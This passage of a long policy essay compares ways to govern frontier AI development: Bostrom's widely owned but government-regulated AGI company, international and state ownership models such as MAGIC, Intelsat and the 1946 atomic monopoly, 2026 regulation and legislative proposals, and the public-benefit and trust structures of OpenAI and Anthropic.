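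Bostrom uses the different classes of share for diplomacy. Anyone might buy shares with one vote each, but only citizens of countries that had agreed to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with more votes. This would give countries that wanted a greater say over AGI a reason to accept the framework.

Investors would have to believe that the American government would not simply take the company. Bostrom expects the temptation to be strong, because an AGI company could make enormous profits, matter greatly to national security and take the blame for lost jobs. He suggests several protections:

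- The government could pledge not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes on it or make foreigners sell their shares, and could put those pledges into laws and treaties.
- The company could place some of its intellectual property with holding companies abroad, and could spread its data centres and perhaps its model weights across several countries.
- Foreign governments could hold cryptographic keys that the data centres need in order to keep running.
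- Influential people at home and abroad could own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure.

Each of *M* countries regularly uses its key to sign and send a message, and the data centres run as long as at least *N* messages arrive. Stopping them takes *M* − *N* + 1 countries. With nine countries and a threshold of four, for example, the data centres would stop if any six countries withheld their messages, but not if only five did.

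The government would keep its power to regulate and even halt development, and other countries could set their own conditions for use within their borders. Bostrom compares the company to Lockheed Martin and other American arms makers, which private shareholders own and the government tightly controls. The government is their main buyer, places its own staff in their facilities, decides who gets a security clearance, can require them to fill its orders first, and can limit foreign ownership.

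He gives three reasons for the plan:

1. People already understand and largely respect property rights, so these may hold up better under pressure than an institution invented for AGI.
2. Wide ownership gives powerful people something to lose if the arrangement collapses. It also offers rival countries a share in the leading project, which might make them a little less eager to race against it, and by Bostrom's calculation it spreads wealth and influence less unequally than an American state project would.
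3. The plan could realistically happen. It resembles what already exists, private investors can supply the money, and nobody has to wait for a treaty.

Anthropic's public share sale in November 2026 moved the industry closer to this model by letting outside investors share in a frontier lab's profits. But insiders kept control, so the sale gives little support to Bostrom's hope that rival powers would accept shares as a real say over AGI.

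### Objections to the plan and Bostrom's replies

The protections against seizure could also hinder safety rules. If a company kept copies of a dangerous model in five countries, an American order to shut it down might cover only one of them. Shareholders who would resist nationalisation would probably also resist a safety rule that cut the value of their shares. Bostrom wants governments to give up the power to expropriate while keeping the power to regulate, but a long enough ban on an AGI company's main product would look much like expropriation to its owners.

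Critics also object that the plan would legitimise vast fortunes for founders and early investors who, in the critics' view, made human extinction more likely. Bostrom replies that these people invested under the existing rules, and that there should be a presumption against confiscating their gains afterwards. Governments could still tax them more heavily, for instance with an extra ten percentage points on incomes above $1 trillion, but a rate close to 100% would break the plan. This is a reasonable reply to the complaint about fairness. It does less to address the worry about incentives, because the prospect of such a fortune could tempt the next founder to take the same risks.

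Company insiders might also use their power for private ends. Bostrom answers that government officials and the heads of charities do this too, so a critic has to show that companies are worse. He also argues that his plan adds a check, because the company and the government could each veto a project, whereas a state-run project needs only the government's approval. The extra veto helps only when one side is more cautious than the other, so it might not stop a system that was both profitable and useful in war.

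Another objection is that companies will make money from activities that harm other people. Bostrom says governments could prohibit these activities and could offer contracts or prizes for beneficial work. But heavy intervention would weaken two of the plan's selling points, that it costs governments little and that it suits the people who now run AI companies. Bostrom replies that the plan permits public spending without requiring it, and that company leaders would mind government investment less than nationalisation or closure.

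Bostrom himself warns that AI might advance too quickly for officials to keep up, because rules take a long time to draft. He compares governing it to a military campaign, which depends on commanders' judgement and cannot run on regulations alone. He therefore suggests regular meetings between the company and a government task force, officials stationed inside the company, or even a public-private partnership. The faster AI develops, the more the outcome would depend on the values and competence of a few people, which also worries supporters of mission-driven control.

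### AI as a normal technology

Bostrom notes that if AGI is just another general-purpose technology, competition is the natural default. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor defend a view of this kind in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, which compares AI to electricity and the internet. They argue that ordinary regulation, adapted and strengthened where necessary, can deal with AI, and that society doesn't need a special body to control it.

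Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to change how they work. The last of these usually takes decades. It is especially slow where mistakes are dangerous, because hospitals, for instance, have safety procedures and legal duties that a new model does not remove. Regulators therefore have time to respond to problems as they appear. Narayanan and Kapoor want most of the rules to apply to the organisations that use AI. They prefer many separate defences to keeping the technology in a few hands, which would create single points of failure.

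Supporters of selling advanced AI under public rules also doubt that competition necessarily makes companies careless. Among self-driving car companies, Waymo built up a good safety record and expanded, while Cruise lost its permits after an accident and later closed its robotaxi business. But a regulator could see that accident and revoke Cruise's permits, and most developers of general-purpose AI have no equivalent permit that could be revoked.

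The case depends partly on how quickly AI is adopted. Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, writes that within four years AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Narayanan and Kapoor can partly explain this, because programmers can test code before they rely on it. But rapid adoption at AI companies is still a problem for their view, because it could speed up AI development itself. The Hugging Face attack is also a problem, because a developer's systems harmed an outside company without AI first spreading slowly through the economy. A defender of the view could fairly call this a security failure with familiar remedies.

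*AI 2027* describes a scenario in which AI advances extremely fast. In November 2025, several of its authors joined Narayanan and Kapoor in publishing a list of conclusions they share. They agreed that a sufficiently strong form of AGI would not be a normal technology if developers built and deployed it in the near future. They disagree mainly about whether such a system is coming soon. Ordinary product rules may well be enough for the AI that most businesses use today, even if they are not enough for later systems.

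### OpenAI's request for shared limits

OpenAI's statement of November 30 defends competition but asks for limits on it. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable, but a developer would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. They write that they "would rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up humanity's control over its future.

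They proposed the limits partly because a company that is cautious alone loses ground to its competitors. OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost". If all laboratories followed the same standards, none would fall behind for being careful.

To measure progress, OpenAI suggests perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to each word or word fragment that actually comes next in a text of *n* fragments, then:

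perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ ln *pᵢ*)

A perfect predictor has a perplexity of 1. A model that always gives the correct fragment a one-in-ten chance has a perplexity of 10, so lower is better. The score is easy to calculate and hard to dispute, provided everyone uses the same text and divides it up the same way. But further training or better tools can make a model much better at carrying out tasks without making it better at predicting text, so a limit based on perplexity alone could miss a dangerous advance. Anews reported that OpenAI proposes to use perplexity alongside other evaluations and wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still reliably monitor what a model does.

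Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the statement leaves out where the first limit should be, who would check that laboratories obey it, and what would happen to any that did not. A law would have to answer these questions. OpenAI recognised part of this difficulty in 2023, when its *Governance of superintelligence* called for "strong public oversight" of the most powerful systems and for people around the world to decide democratically on their bounds, but admitted that nobody at the company yet knew how to design a mechanism for this.

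### How strong the rules are at the end of 2026

The European Union has the broadest formal powers. Its AI Act has placed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Developers of the most capable models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict it or take it off the European market. It can also fine developers up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. However, the Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has much less power over what an American company does with an unreleased model.

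In the United States, states have written most of the binding rules. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report critical incidents. Illinois and New York have also passed laws. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company that has just raised tens of billions of dollars. The California and New York laws should help officials find out what developers are doing, but neither requires developers to get permission before releasing a model.

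The federal government has relied on a voluntary agreement. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported. Amodei welcomed it but warned that even one company backing out of its commitments would endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026).

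Amodei's own proposals for federal law, published on November 30, show much of what is missing. He wants developers to assess the risks of the models they use internally as well as those they sell, and government agencies or licensed outsiders to test the models. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with much the same access as employees. Developers would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to improve its successors, and the government could block a model's training or use if its safeguards were inadequate for its abilities. States could set stricter rules, and people harmed by AI could still sue a company that had followed the law.

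These proposals would supply much of the public half of Bostrom's plan. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). Federal legislation has largely stalled, though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to be more willing to pass an AI safety bill, but thinks the White House could be unreceptive.

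## The case for public or international ownership

Regulated AI companies still decide everything the rules don't cover, and a charity's directors decide for themselves what its mission requires. Some people therefore want the most capable systems to be owned by a state, or by several states jointly.

The founders of OpenAI's nonprofit chose its purpose, and its directors interpret it. A legislature that set up a public AI laboratory could write the mandate, vote on the budget every year, question the laboratory's leaders and change the law if it disliked what they did. Courts could overturn decisions that went beyond the mandate, and voters could replace the legislature. Sharma and Monalisa argue in *Are Tech Companies Gambling With Human Safety in the Race for AI?* that citizens can vote a government out and challenge its laws, but companies that compete for capital largely decide how fast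 AI advances.

However, a legislature's mandate can be as vague as a charity's mission, and secrecy makes a mandate hard to enforce. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew that the Manhattan Project existed, and Bostrom notes that Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president. Voters have even less control over an international body, because they elect governments, which appoint delegates, who oversee the staff. The accountability argument works best for a national agency that operates openly, but a laboratory guarding dangerous models may not be able to operate that way.

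### Four designs

Most proposals follow one of four designs. None exists yet for frontier AI, so the table describes either what supporters propose or how the institution they want to copy works.

| | Manhattan-style project | CERN-style centre | MAGIC consortium | Intelsat-style organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | One government, perhaps with contractors | Member states jointly | Signatory states jointly | Member states, which invest in it |
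| Who decides on release | The president and appointed officials | A council of member states | The consortium, once it judges a system safe | A board with votes weighted by use |
| Who may use the system | The armed forces and government first | Mainly researchers | Signatory states | Members and paying customers |
| Who pays | One country's taxpayers | Member governments | Signatory governments | Members put in capital and users pay charges |
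| Does it sell anything? | Not at first | Little or nothing | Not at first, but members might later profit from its systems | Yes |

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the American government would be running some kind of AGI project by 2027 or 2028. He thought start-ups could not keep their secrets from China. He did not necessarily expect formal nationalisation, and suggested that the laboratories might work for the government much as Lockheed Martin does. Bostrom uses the same comparison for his own plan. The main difference between the two plans is that Aschenbrenner's project would take orders from the government, while Bostrom's company would make its own decisions within limits the government set.

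CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, belongs to its member states. Each has one vote on its council, and its founding convention rules out military work and requires CERN to make its results public. In *CERN for AI* (2024), Juijn and colleagues proposed a European counterpart for AI. An AI centre would probably have to give up some of the openness that attracts scientists to CERN, because nobody can take back model weights once they are published.

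Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, proposed the most restrictive design. One highly secure laboratory would be the only place in the world where anyone could legally train advanced models. Governments that signed the treaty would make cloud companies refuse any training run above a set amount of computation. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the European Union's AI Act presumes a model poses systemic risk. Signatories would also track advanced chips and refuse to export them to countries that had not signed.

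The consortium would begin with models about as capable as those already in use and try to prove them safe before it built stronger ones. If it could not do so, it would stop and wait for a scientific breakthrough. Its first products would be scientific results, such as medical advances, which it could share with every member at little or no extra cost. *Taking control* (2023) recommends the same consortium as a way to give the world democratic oversight of dangerous systems.

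Hausenloy and colleagues admit that better algorithms could let developers build powerful models with less computation. They propose lowering the computation limit over time, which would bring a growing number of ordinary developers under the ban. They do not address whether governments would agree to such a ban.

### How Intelsat sold a publicly owned service

Governments can own a technology together and still sell it, as they did with Intelsat, an international satellite organisation founded in 1964. Will MacAskill and Rose Hadshar propose it as a model in Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025).

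Intelsat's members invested capital, paid for the satellite service they used and received a return on their investment. They also got free access to its inventions and technical data. Intelsat bought its satellites from companies that competed for the contracts. COMSAT, an American company that Congress created in 1962, managed the system for Intelsat's first 15 years. Telephone companies and other carriers held half of COMSAT's shares and the public held the rest, while the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Private investors therefore had a part in Intelsat even though it was a treaty organisation.

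Votes depended on use, which at first gave the United States about 60%. The rules guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%, so nothing could pass without it, but it needed allies for important decisions. If it wanted to award a satellite contract that every European member opposed, it needed another 12.5% of the votes for the first 60 days, and Canada, Australia and Japan had only 8.5% between them. After 60 days the requirement fell to 8.5%, so those three countries were enough and the Europeans could no longer block the contract. In practice, the members made most decisions unanimously.

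Intelsat's later history suggests that public ownership may not remove the pressure to sell. Competition from regional satellite systems and fibre-optic cables forced it to cut its prices, and its members privatised it in 2001. A public AI laboratory that sold its models would have no private shareholders, but it could still face pressure from any rivals to release a model early.

MacAskill's later proposal would remove the rivals by giving one international project a monopoly on AGI. MacAskill (2026) presents it as work in progress in *My favourite version of an international AGI project*. In the full text, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, he argues that most of the benefits would come from this monopoly and from making it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. A small group of democracies would found the project, and the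 United States would hold 52% of the votes. That share might persuade the United States to join, but it would limit how far the other members could restrain it.

### The atomic monopoly of 1946 and its end in 1954

The United States has already tried state ownership of a powerful new technology. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the federal government owned all fissile material (the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction) and nearly every plant that could produce it. Congress put a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, in charge of weapons and research, and set up a committee of its own members to oversee it. The law prohibited patents on atomic weapons and treated most information about atomic energy as secret from the moment anyone produced it.

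Companies still had a role when the US government owned nuclear production. General Electric ran the plutonium works at Hanford under contract, as Union Carbide did with uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The government owned the plants and the material, and companies supplied much of the engineering.

In the same year, the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would have owned or managed the world's uranium mines and dangerous atomic plants, much as MAGIC would hold all advanced AI. The talks failed. The Soviet Union wanted the Americans to give up their bombs before inspections and controls were in place, and the Americans insisted on the opposite order.

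In 1954 Congress allowed private companies to own and run reactors under licences from the commission. The government kept the weapons and continued to own the reactor fuel, which it let licensed companies use. Congress had several reasons for the change:

- The Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb in 1949 and Britain had followed in 1952, so strict secrecy protected less than it had in 1946.
- The commission had put most of its effort into weapons. No American power station yet supplied the public with nuclear electricity, while Britain and the Soviet Union were building their own.
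- In December 1953 President Eisenhower had offered to share peaceful atomic technology with other countries, which the 1946 law largely prevented.
- Manufacturers and electricity companies wanted to enter the business, and many Republicans, who then controlled Congress, disliked a state monopoly over a new source of power.

Supporters of public ownership of AI now make an argument similar to the earlier objection that private companies would profit from a technology taxpayers had funded. In *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, Senator Bernie Sanders's office bases the public's claim on the collective knowledge and creative work that companies used to build their models.

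Many companies still hesitated to build reactors after 1954 because insurers would not cover the worst accidents. In 1957 Congress limited total liability for an accident to $560 million and promised that the government would pay up to $500 million of it. Alex Karp, chief executive of the software company Palantir, has argued that AI companies face the same difficulty. According to NDTV's *Nationalise Us, Please*, he said that a company with unlimited liability could only ask the government to take over. The 1957 law shows that governments have another option, although it left victims or taxpayers to bear any loss above the limit.

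The atomic precedent supports state ownership of a technology while people understand it poorly, with licensing later. It also shows that a state can own one critical ingredient, such as uranium, and let companies run the reactors. The closest equivalent in AI is probably advanced chips, which are physical objects that only a few factories can make. Model weights fit the comparison poorly because a thief can copy them and leave the originals in place.

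Other parts of the precedent don't apply well to AI. The government already owned the atomic plants in 1946 because it had paid for them during the war, whereas private investors own today's AI laboratories and would have a constitutional right to compensation if the government took them over. Congress could also license power reactors while keeping bombs under government control, because they are different machines. The same AI model can write a customer's software and find weaknesses in someone else's, so the government couldn't separate civilian from military AI as easily.

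The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote and regulate nuclear power until Congress split the two jobs in 1974. A state that owned an AI laboratory would face a similar conflict if the same officials were responsible for the laboratory's progress and its safety.

### Slow treaties, leaked secrets and unwilling states

Bostrom first objects that an international project would take too long. Governments would have to negotiate a treaty, find the money and build an organisation with little experience, and international bodies often work slowly even once they exist.

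Intelsat shows that an international project can move quickly. Its founders signed their agreement two years after Congress authorised the system, launched a satellite the next year and covered every inhabited continent by 1969. They managed this because the United States negotiated with a small group of allies, kept the United Nations out of the talks and left the hardest questions for a later agreement. But even two years is a long time in AI, where the leading American companies are only a few months apart. Hausenloy and colleagues propose halting everyone else's advanced work, which would keep a slow project from falling behind, but only if the ban comes first and holds.

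Bostrom also doubts that an international laboratory could keep secrets, because its staff would come from many countries and might have diplomatic protection. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest strict background checks, separate teams that know little of each other's work, and computers cut off from the internet. They also suggest that many countries could join the ban while only a few take part in the most sensitive research. They note that the American military kept the nature of the Manhattan Project secret even though 130,000 people worked on it at its peak.

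Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed details of the plutonium bomb to the Soviet Union. Bostrom worries about this kind of leak. However, private companies may be no better at keeping secrets. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights from American companies.

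The hardest problem is that powerful states may be unwilling to cooperate. A joint project would not stop other countries or companies from building AGI unless governments agreed to ban rival projects, and Bostrom sees little political will for that. If governments became willing, he suggests, they might instead accept an international company with shares open to all. He concedes that China might be more willing to close its own projects for an intergovernmental one than for a company. Other countries might also see an intergovernmental project as more legitimate and prefer that the United States could not tax its profits.

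MacAskill and Hadshar reply that the United States could have built a satellite system alone and chose to share it. It wanted influence in developing countries, and it feared that AT&T, then the dominant American telephone company, would otherwise build a private monopoly that served only rich countries. Forethought adds that the United States depends more on its allies for AI than it did for satellites, since it needs chips from TSMC in Taiwan and chipmaking machines from ASML in the Netherlands. This gives some reason to think the United States might share an AGI project with its allies, but much less reason to expect rivals to join. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and launched its own system, and AGI would matter far more to the military than communication satellites did.

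### Proposals in 2026

In June 2026 Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a half stake in each of the largest American AI companies. According to AP's *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership of AI* (2026), companies with at least $200 million in annual AI sales would pay a one-time 50% tax in stock. The president would nominate a seven-member commission, subject to Senate approval, to manage the shares and use their voting rights to block harmful decisions.

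Sanders estimates that the fund would be worth nearly $7 trillion. Paying out 5% a year would cost $350 billion, or just over $1,000 for each American. Unless companies such as Anthropic started paying dividends, the fund would have to sell shares to make the payments, and it would lose votes with each sale.

Even half of the shareholder votes might not give the public a say over releases, because managers make those decisions under the board's oversight. *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Senator Bernie Sanders's office, also calls for equal public representation on each company's board. With half the seats, public directors could probably block a dangerous release, but they could not pass safety measures that all the other directors opposed.

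The bill has virtually no chance of passing, according to TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants*. Wiblin counts only 56 Democratic seats even in the new Senate, and a bill normally needs 60 votes to proceed and 67 to override a veto.

President Trump has shown interest in a smaller public stake. TAG24 cites a report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to use shares in AI companies to fund investment accounts for children, while Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick preferred a sovereign wealth fund. Either plan could give the public income without control over releases. BOL News' *Pentagon’s Emil Michael urges Trump administration to reject government stakes in AI* reports that Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, opposes any government stake in AI companies, even though the administration has taken 10% of Intel and a "golden share" in U.S. Steel.

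A golden share lets a government veto certain decisions. In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim notes that some people want governments to hold such shares in AI companies and use them when public safety is at risk. This would give the public control but no income from the companies.

Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, goes further, comparing AI to a weapon of mass destruction and arguing that oligarchs should not hold it. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett argued in May for nationalising parts of the industry. Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, instead thinks the state would do better as a referee. Adam Thierer, in R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), points out that major technological revolutions regularly bring calls for government control or ownership. That is a reason for scepticism,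 but Congress accepted such a call for atomic energy and kept a government monopoly for eight years.

The American government has also stopped a model without owning its developer. In June it used export controls to shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 over domestic cybersecurity concerns, according to Leicht (2026) in *The Moonshot*. A government may therefore not need to buy a company just to be able to halt its systems. Ownership would matter more if the government wanted to choose what the laboratory worked on or collect the profits.

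The shutdown gave other countries a reason to want their own AI, because they lost access as a side effect of American policy. Leicht argues that a country would have to build a frontier system itself to have real independence. That system could be privately owned. When Italy's Five Star Movement called for "state-run" AI in September, Il Foglio's *Governments are no longer Big Tech’s worst nightmare* (2026) objected that private Italian or European companies could also keep data under national control.

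Governments have so far shown more interest in joint oversight of frontier AI than in joint ownership. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

On December 2, seven European countries, including France, Germany and Italy, launched something closer to a CERN for AI. The European Future AI Initiative will have a nonprofit laboratory owned by a consortium of states, according to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle : sept pays européens lancent le laboratoire EFAI*. Of the just over €1 billion for the first phase, private partners have pledged €800 million over five years in money, computing time and engineering help. The governments are considering adding 100 million hours of processor time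 a year, enough to keep about 11,400 processors running continuously.

Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* reports that the laboratory is expected to open in the second quarter of 2027. Its founders want to practise open science and create companies from its results, but have not yet decided on what terms it will publish its models.

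## Companies that sell AI but are legally bound to a mission

OpenAI and Anthropic sell AI on the open market, but both have accepted legal limits on their freedom to put profit first. Their arrangements are a compromise between a private seller and a mission-driven owner. Sales bring in far more money than donors ever did, and the legal limits are supposed to give people responsible for the company's mission the final say on dangerous decisions.

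Supporters of the compromise argue that a careful organisation can't study the most capable systems, or set an example to the companies that build them, unless it can afford to build them too. It can raise the money without giving up control, because income rights and control rights can go to different people. Anthropic's share sale is good evidence for this. The base offering alone raised $81.3 billion from buyers whose shares cannot outvote either the founders or the trust, The Tech Portal reported. They bought even though, according to NDTV Profit, the prospectus included a warning that the company might delay or abandon opportunities for the sake of its mission.

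How well a legal commitment to a mission works depends on its wording and who can enforce it. Both companies started from Delaware's law on public benefit corporations (PBCs) and added to it in different ways.

### The duty to balance

A company becomes a public benefit corporation (PBC) by naming a public benefit in its certificate of incorporation, the founding document it files with the state. Its board must then balance the stockholders' returns, the interests of the people the company affects, and the named benefit, but the statute doesn't rank these three.

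The law also protects directors generously. A director who has no personal conflict of interest and has looked into the matter meets the duty with any decision that a person of ordinary, sound judgement could approve. A board could hold back a profitable model because of a serious risk and be safe in court. It would probably be just as safe if it considered the risk and released the model anyway, so the law rarely forces a board to hold back.

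The PBC form may matter most when somebody wants to buy the company. In Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. The price was so far above what advisers thought Twitter was worth that the directors would have breached their duty by refusing, even if they thought Musk was the wrong owner. The directors of a PBC could have taken that concern into account. An AI company might need that freedom to refuse a reckless buyer.

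Only stockholders can sue over how directors balance competing interests. Those suing must together own at least 2% of the shares. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough when that is less than 2%. People the company harms have no claim under these provisions, because directors owe them no duty they could enforce.

Anthropic's listing therefore made such a lawsuit much easier to bring. At the offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 2% stake would have cost about $22 billion. An investor now needs only about 24,100 shares, worth about $2 million at that price. A charity could buy that many to defend the mission, but a hedge fund could as easily buy them to complain that the company was too cautious. Either would still have to overcome directors' legal protections.

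A PBC must also report to its stockholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit. The board sets the objectives and chooses the standards for measuring progress. The company doesn't have to publish the report or have an outsider check it unless its certificate requires it to. A simple majority of the voting shares is enough to turn a PBC into a conventional company, unless the certificate requires a larger one. Before 2020, conversion required two-thirds.

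Few public benefit corporations (PBCs) are publicly traded. Those that are include the eyewear company Warby Parker and the insurer Lemonade. These companies rarely have to choose between profit and the safety of strangers. Sarah Kreps, a professor at Cornell, told Boston 25 News that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly.

### OpenAI's structure since October 2025

In October 2025 OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation (PBC) called OpenAI Group. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holds a 26% stake (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Microsoft announced at the time of the restructuring that it held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

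Under the memorandum of understanding between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the Foundation alone appoints the company's directors for as long as it holds a special class of share, Class N. (Anthropic's Class N shares, by contrast, carry no general vote.) Microsoft appoints no OpenAI directors, although its stake is slightly larger than the Foundation's. OpenAI needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or let any other shares vote for directors.

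The memorandum gives the Foundation the "sole" power to appoint directors but only "the power" to remove them, which the campaigners at Not For Private Gain describe as a "non-exclusive right to fire PBC directors". If other shareholders can also dismiss directors, they could remove one who had blocked a profitable launch, although the Foundation would choose the replacement.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to a model or halt its release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. A contract also gives the committee the right to approve the company's actions on safety and security. Its chair, Zico Kolter, can attend every meeting of the company's board but cannot be a member.

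The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) describes similar conditions, which require the Foundation to have, within a year, at least two directors who do not also serve on the company's board. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and is only a non-voting observer at the company, so he and Kolter are two such directors. Christiano had been a trustee of Anthropic's trust, according to TheWrap's *After OpenAI’s Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*.

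Many of the other directors sit on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that in their position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". California's remedy is to have the company's compliance officer and outside lawyers train them each year on where their duties lie. The Foundation itself also has money at stake, since its shares pay for its charitable work. If its safety committee stopped a lucrative release, the Foundation would bear part of the cost.

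### What OpenAI's directors may consider on safety

Under the memorandum, the company's certificate must require its directors to consider only the mission on "safety and security issues", not stockholders' financial interests "or any other interest". Not for Private Gain calls this requirement the most important of 20 concessions that the two states obtained. On these issues, it replaces the directors' duty to balance interests with a duty much closer to a charity's. This restores part of the first safeguard that the coalition had expected OpenAI to lose.

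However, the memorandum doesn't define a safety and security issue. A decision to halt a dangerous model clearly qualifies, but it is less clear whether a launch date does, or the division of computing power between safety research and products. If the directors treat such a choice as commercial, they can go back to weighing the mission against other interests.

The mission of benefiting all of humanity also covers more than caution. A director could sincerely believe that a release would help millions of people or keep a less careful rival out of the lead, or could argue that the revenue would pay for safer models later. The clause stops directors from considering investors' returns for their own sake, but not from treating money as a means to the mission. Outsiders would find it hard to enforce that distinction.

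California's attorney general can take a dispute over the memorandum to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The memorandum sets no penalty for a breach, and a future attorney general could agree with OpenAI to end it. OpenAI must give 21 days' notice before the Foundation consents to a sale of control, a change of mission or a reduction in the Foundation's own rights, but it doesn't have to give such notice before releasing a model. Officials might hear of a release at one of their quarterly meetings with the company's senior staff, or only when it becomes public.

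Robert Weissman of the campaign group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did dismiss Sam Altman in November 2023, but that is only partial evidence against his claim. Altman was back within days, and an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust rather than to concerns about safety. The powers written down in 2025 are clearer than those the board had then, but it is still unclear whether the committee would use them against a determined chief executive.

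### Anthropic's trust and founders

Anthropic's directors must balance money against the mission, even on safety questions. How firmly the company is bound to its mission depends on who elects them. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) describes how the board's seven seats were divided before the share sale. The prospectus changed how three of those seats are filled.

| Seats | Who chose the director before the offering | Who chooses the director now |
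|---|---|---|
| Four | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, through its Class T share |
| Two | Common stockholders | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands |
| One | Investors with preferred shares | All voting shareholders, with 50.1% of the vote in the founders' hands |

The seven co-founders decide by majority how to vote their Class F share, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*. Four of them can therefore choose three directors and settle any other general shareholder vote.

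Anthropic's trust is meant to have five trustees, who serve one-year terms and elect their own successors. The company looks for people with experience in AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise. The founders helped select the first trustees, and Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas told Stokel-Walker that the arrangement was "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, became known for his work in global health.

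The trust's right to elect a majority of the board doesn't guarantee that its directors are always a majority. In early October 2026, as loops points out, one of the trust's four seats was empty. That left three directors elected by the trust and three who weren't, with the chief executive, Dario Amodei, entitled to break a tie. The trust could end a deadlock by filling the seat, but until it did, Amodei had the deciding vote.

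Accounts of who can overrule the trust differ, partly because Anthropic rewrote its certificate for the offering. Anthropic acknowledged in 2023 that large enough majorities of stockholders could change the trust without the trustees' consent. But loops found no such mechanism in the certificate in force before the offering. That certificate required the trust's consent to convert its share into ordinary stock, so loops concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published.

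The prospectus also adds Class E shares for employees other than the co-founders, which carry votes on limited matters and no claim on profits. Mowshowitz explains that these votes depend almost entirely on how much stock employees have pledged to charity. On his reading of the filing, the founders and employees can now overrule the trust together, while Amazon and Google hold shares without a general vote.

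That gives some protection against investors, and the link to charitable pledges favours staff who have already given up part of their gains. But employees aren't neutral: in 2023 OpenAI's staff, who held valuable equity, joined Microsoft and other investors in pressing for Altman's return, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. Anthropic's general counsel assured worried customers at the time that the same thing could not happen at Anthropic. The trust may be less likely to cause a sudden crisis, since it acts only through directors, but it is also slower and easier to resist.

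The special share held by Anthropic's founders eventually lapses. Until it does, the trust's majority operates alongside a very powerful group of founders. The company even uses an exemption from stock exchange rules to put Daniela Amodei, its president and Dario Amodei's sister, on the committee that nominates directors. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, the board will divide into three groups with staggered three-year terms once most of the founders have left. A hostile investor would then usually need more than one annual meeting to win the seats that shareholders elect.

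### What the share sale changed

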